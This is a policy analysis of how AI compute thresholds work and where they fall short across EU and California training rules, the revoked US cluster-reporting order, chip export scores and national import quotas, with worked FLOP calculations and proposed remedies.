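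Training thresholds count the computation used to train one model, in FLOP. Cluster thresholds measure the speed of a group of connected chips, in FLOP/s. Export thresholds rate a single chip or add up the chips going to one country. The units are easy to confuse. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and EU rules, mistakenly expands the "FLOPs" in training thresholds as operations per second. Read that way, a threshold of 10²⁶ would describe a machine with about 100 billion H100s, some 5,000 times the world's stock.

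| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | about 10²³ FLOP of training | Documentation, copyright policy | Applies; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP of training | Testing, risk assessment, incident reports | Applies; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP of training | Transparency duties, strictest for companies with revenue above $500 million | In force |
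| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP of training, or a cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US chip rule of 2022 | Fast arithmetic plus fast links | Export licence | Replaced in 2023 |
| US chip rule of 2023 | Performance score of 4,800 | Export licence | Amended several times since |
| US AI diffusion framework | About 50,000 H100s per country | Cap on imports | Withdrawn May 2025 |

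### Laws that count training computation

The EU has the lowest thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must also assess its risks, test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

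EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package but left the threshold unchanged. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the package's final text in June. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10²⁵ and marks no amendment to that article.

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, passed in September 2025 and has a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law originally covered distilled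 models and set a minimum training cost of $100 million, but lawmakers dropped both provisions in March 2026 and adopted California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

Congress has passed no comparable law, although a bipartisan House draft would add a federal definition. The state thresholds may not last, because a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

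### From chips to a training total

The Commission's guidelines give a formula that links a chip count to these laws:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits. At 35 percent of that speed, 10,000 of them do 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP a day. They reach the EU threshold in about 33 days and California's in about 331. The table uses the same 35 percent for other stocks of chips.

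| Chips | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Nvidia H20s | 223 days | 6 years |
| 2,048 H800s, as used for DeepSeek-V3 | 161 days | 4.4 years |
| 10,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 41 days | 413 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 33 days | 331 days |
| 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | 13 days | 132 days |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 4 days | 41 days |
| Colossus 2 | 7 hours | 3 days |

A country with 10,000 modern chips can train a model that the EU would regulate, while reaching California's threshold takes a much larger cluster or a much longer training run. A chip count can show which countries could reach a threshold, but only the developer knows how long a run lasted.

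Developers can also badly misapply the formula. A developer who entered the 100 percent that Nvidia's monitoring tool can show, instead of the fraction of peak performance the chips achieved, would calculate that 10,000 H100s cross the EU threshold in 12 days instead of 33.

Numerical precision can also lead developers to misreport their compute. The guidelines count every operation equally, however many bits it uses, but their worked example uses the H100's 16-bit speed. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 H100s for 20 days at 8 bits and reaches 35 percent of the chip's peak 8-bit speed, for a total of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it copies the 16-bit speed from the example, it will report 6 × 10²⁴ and conclude that the extra duties don't apply. That mistake is well outside the 30 percent error the Commission allows, but even within that margin, a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ when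 its true total is just over the threshold.

A developer can check a chip-based estimate by counting operations directly. For many language models, the total is about 6 × weights × training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip-based estimate for its pretraining is about 3.4 × 10²⁴, so V3 was probably at about a third of the EU threshold. But the Commission offers this shortcut only for dense models, which use every weight for every token. V3 does not, and using all 671 billion of its weights in the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

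### What developers may leave out

Law-makers also have to decide which computation belongs to a model. Under the EU guidelines, developers add up the computation used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private training text, including any text they throw away. They leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of any "parent" model from which they distilled the new one. California's law also adds fine-tuning to the total, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide for developers.

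Leaving safety tests out of the compute count is sensible, because counting them would give a developer near the threshold a reason to test less. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) include avoiding that incentive among the aims of the seven accounting principles in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They also warn that ambiguity about what to count could create loopholes.

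Distillation is the largest such gap. Suppose a developer asks a stronger model for a trillion tokens of answers, and that model does 140 billion operations per token. Generating the answers takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.4 percent of the EU threshold. If the stronger model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, none of that counts toward the developer's total. The exclusion is hard to avoid, since a developer can't know how much compute a competitor used to train its model, and including that compute would push even tiny distilled models over the threshold. But it lets a laboratory gain much of a stronger model's ability without the legal duties.

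### How a training threshold goes out of date

People who call the EU's threshold outdated often disagree about whether to raise or lower it. As methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given ability, so a threshold meant to cover models with that ability has to fall. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise, because the largest training runs keep growing.

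| Aim | Yearly change | Where 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 should be three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every model as able as those at the 2023 line | Divide by 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Cover only models as close to the largest runs as in 2023 | Multiply by 5 | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |

The two answers differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The lower one is close to the 10²³ floating-point operations at which the EU starts treating a model as general-purpose.

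The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that California's fixed compute threshold will miss models that reach the same ability with less compute and still flag older, inefficient ones. It assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, which matches the early study of AlexNet. Language model efficiency has improved about twice as fast, so the problem is probably worse than Reason thinks.

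France and Germany made the second complaint and wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks the Commission might set aside. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

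California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold will also cover many more models later. JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030.

A threshold can also separate models of similar ability. By Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, Grok 4 exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶, but GPT-5, which scored slightly higher, does not. Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored almost as well, falls below both laws' thresholds. These estimates are rough, but GPT-5's would have to be 50% higher to reach 10²⁶.

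A weaker model can also be riskier. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Computation after training

A model can also answer a question better by reasoning for longer before it answers, and no training threshold counts that compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that this undermined laws built on pretraining. He thought, as many others did at the time, that pretraining might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's record shows pretraining loss falling much faster in 2026, which is evidence against that part of his argument. The EU does count reinforcement learning, because it is part of cumulative training compute.

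His point about the reasoning itself still holds, and adding inference to the total wouldn't fix the problem. A chain of 100,000 tokens, at 140 billion operations per token, takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. About 700 million answers of that length would match one training run at the EU threshold. The extra reasoning can make a large difference to one answer while adding almost nothing to the total.

### The case for a cheap first filter

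In a well-known 2024 paper, Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed compute threshold is a poor way to identify dangerous models. She recommended that governments use thresholds that change with the technology and combine compute with other measures of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in a paper of the same year. They accept that training compute is a crude proxy, and argue that regulators should use it only to select models for closer examination, then base the developer's obligations on what that examination finds. This first filter is practical because a developer can estimate a model's training compute with little effort before training it, and can't easily hide a very large run from its cloud provider. Most companies are also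 far below the threshold and can ignore the rule.

In the EU, a developer has to estimate a large training run's total compute before it starts, because the chips must be reserved in advance. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP. It can then argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission compares the model with the best ones available at the time of notification, so the bar for counting as one of the most advanced rises as models improve, even though the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stays fixed. Promising safeguards doesn't exempt a developer, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

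The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, according to its *General FAQ*. It could do this to a model like Kimi K2 Thinking. The provision answers Hooker well in principle, but officials have to notice the model first, and the threshold was meant to save them from examining every model.

California has only half of this. The state's technology department will review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but lawmakers have to pass them. The threshold does lead to lighter duties, though. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies, with companies designing their own safety practices and government checking their claims. If the purpose is to collect evidence, wrongly including a model mostly adds some paperwork.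 Missing a model that should be covered is more serious, because the evidence would then come only from companies that train with a lot of compute.

### The speed of a cluster

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one threshold for training and another for hardware. The hardware threshold applied to clusters with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s whose machines were in one data centre and connected by networks faster than 100 gigabits a second. Anyone who acquired or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) found in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the United States still had no comprehensive AI statute in August 2026.

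The order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second but did not specify the numerical precision. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision but only about 51,000 at 8-bit. The largest AI site in the world in August 2024 had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, so its owner would have had to report it if the threshold meant 8-bit operations, but not if it meant 16-bit.

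The threshold would also have needed frequent updates. Colossus 2 is now at eleven times the threshold at 16-bit precision, and a company needs only about 40,000 Blackwell chips to reach it. Renting left another gap because the reporting duty fell on whoever possessed the cluster. A laboratory that rented 40,000 H100s from each of three cloud companies could have exceeded the threshold without anyone having to report it. Linked sites raise a similar problem because the order applied the threshold to each data centre separately.

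Even so, this was the only rule that would have improved national chip counts directly. Reports from owners would have replaced guesses from satellite images with figures for location and speed, at least in the United States, but would not have shown occupancy or who was renting the chips.

### Limits on single chips

In October 2022, American export rules tested chips on two properties, and Nvidia got round the test by slowing the links in its A800 and H800. Since October 2023 the main test has been a score called total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 at both 16 bits (989 × 16) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8). Multiplying by the bits avoids the ambiguity of the cluster rule, as long as a chip's speed doubles when the precision halves.

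A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence, and so do some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area. The score does not include memory bandwidth. The table includes Huawei's 910C for comparison, although the export limits on Nvidia's chips don't apply to it.

| Chip | Score | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 3,200 |
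| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the rule. The chip has half the permitted score but more memory bandwidth than the forbidden H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth, but it relented that summer. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would consider chips for sale to China case by case if they were under two ceilings, a score of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both, while the B200 exceeds both.

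Export limits on chips control where the hardware goes, so they did not stop Chinese firms from renting restricted chips abroad. Washington addressed such rentals in November with a separate rule on remote access.

### National quotas

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which capped exports of computing power to most countries (CNAS, *Global Compute and National Security*, 2025). Close allies were exempt. Most other countries could each import chips with a combined performance score of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and companies could apply for separate allowances. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

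If the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year in the Emirates' import deal are Blackwells, one year's imports would equal about 25 times the old national quota.

The quota had the same faults as the score it was based on. A country could have filled it with 50,000 H100s or with about 20,000 GB300s. On Epoch AI's index, the GB300s could run as many agents as 500,000 H100s. A country that wanted AI services could therefore have got ten times as much from the same quota by waiting for the GB300. Because the quota applied to imports, a company could also have rented more chips in a country that had no cap.

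ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called for limiting China's total AI compute to 10 percent of America's. His proposal took memory and network bandwidth into account, but the choice of whose chips to count matters just as much, because it can determine whether China is over the limit. If America's capacity is the 16 million H100 equivalents that its cloud companies hold, the limit is 1.6 million. Chinese firms own about 1.2 million, which is under the limit, but about 1.8 million are on Chinese soil and Chinese firms can use 2.8 million, both of which are over it.

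ChinaTalk objects to a cap on totals for a different reason. It compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each, one with about 1.55 million chips and the other with about 7 million weaker ones, and argues that only the first could train the next generation of leading models. That is too strong if the second country could be as inventive as DeepSeek or Huawei have been, but the largest training run each country could do would still differ.

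Moolenaar's later SCALE Act drops the total. It would allow exports of chips with up to 110 percent of the performance of the best chips that China can make at scale. Which chips qualify depends on how officials measure performance. If the benchmark is the Ascend 910C, the limit for 16-bit speed is 880 trillion operations a second, which would narrowly exclude the H100 and easily allow the H20. The limit for memory bandwidth is 3,520 gigabytes a second, which would allow the H100 but exclude the H20.

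### What the remedies would cost

Updating the threshold is the easiest remedy. The EU can do it without a new act of Parliament, and Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. But the possibility of changes makes it harder for developers to know which rules will apply to a training run planned for next year. Updates are also likely to come late. In the year after France and Germany's complaint, the compute used to train leading models probably grew about fivefold while the threshold stayed the same. A regulator also has to choose between lowering the threshold as a given level of ability takes less compute to reach and raising it as frontier models use more.

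Capability tests come closer to what lawmakers care about, but they need staff, computing power and access to the model, and they can't be run until there is a model to test. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the EU's evaluation unit at 36 people. With 30 models over the compute threshold, that would be about one person per model. Outside evaluators can help, though the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that their methods may be inconsistent at first. Tests also become outdated quickly, and the choice of tests can change the result a lot, as it did for DeepSeek V4. Testing every model would be wasteful, but it is feasible to test the ones a compute filter selects, plus a few that officials pick for other reasons.

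A third option is to regulate companies instead of models. Another Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) describes the usual debate over whether to regulate models or their uses, and finds serious objections to both. A rule for companies avoids disputes over which computation belongs to which model, because it covers everything the company makes, including distilled models and those it keeps for its own staff. California already does this in part by reserving its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Revenue is easy to check, but it measures last year's sales, so a start-up with little revenue gets the lighter rules even if its model is powerful, while a rich company may get the heavier ones even if its model is unremarkable.

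A spending threshold would fit better, but prices change. At $2 per H100-hour and 35 percent of peak performance, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 79 million chip-hours and costs about $159 million. New York's abandoned $100 million floor would have made no difference at first, but once computing prices fell by more than 37 percent, it would have started to exempt models that the FLOP threshold was meant to catch.

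Officials can add memory bandwidth to chip limits with almost no extra work, because manufacturers publish it. But American companies would lose some sales, and designers can keep chips just below two limits as they did with one. Bandwidth alone is also a poor measure of usefulness, since the H200's extra bandwidth increased output only slightly in Amazon's test. A limit based on an inference index would be more accurate for the chosen workload, but lawyers would then argue about which workload to use.

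Arnold and Bernardo's comments for the Institute for Law & AI, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), praise the group for recognising that different policies need different coverage criteria. That principle seems right for compute thresholds too. A transparency law can use a rough threshold, because a regulator who includes the wrong model can exempt it the next month. An export rule needs a more careful one, because a chip sold by mistake will work for years and nobody can recall it.

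### Countries A and B under the thresholds

A's largest site has the equivalent of 15,400 H100s and B's has 150,000. At the fractions of peak assumed earlier, A's site reaches the EU threshold in about 13 days and California's in about 127. B's site takes one day to reach the EU threshold and ten to reach California's. But A's methods need half as much computation to train an equally good model, so if B trains one with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, A can match it with 6 × 10²⁵. California's law would then apply only to B's developer, while the EU's would apply to both.

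Under the revoked American order, B's site would have been reportable, at 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. None of A's ten sites would have been reportable, even if A had joined them with fast fibre. If B had to import its chips, a quota of 50,000 H100s would have limited it to a quarter of its present stock. The same quota would not have reduced A's stock if A makes its own chips.
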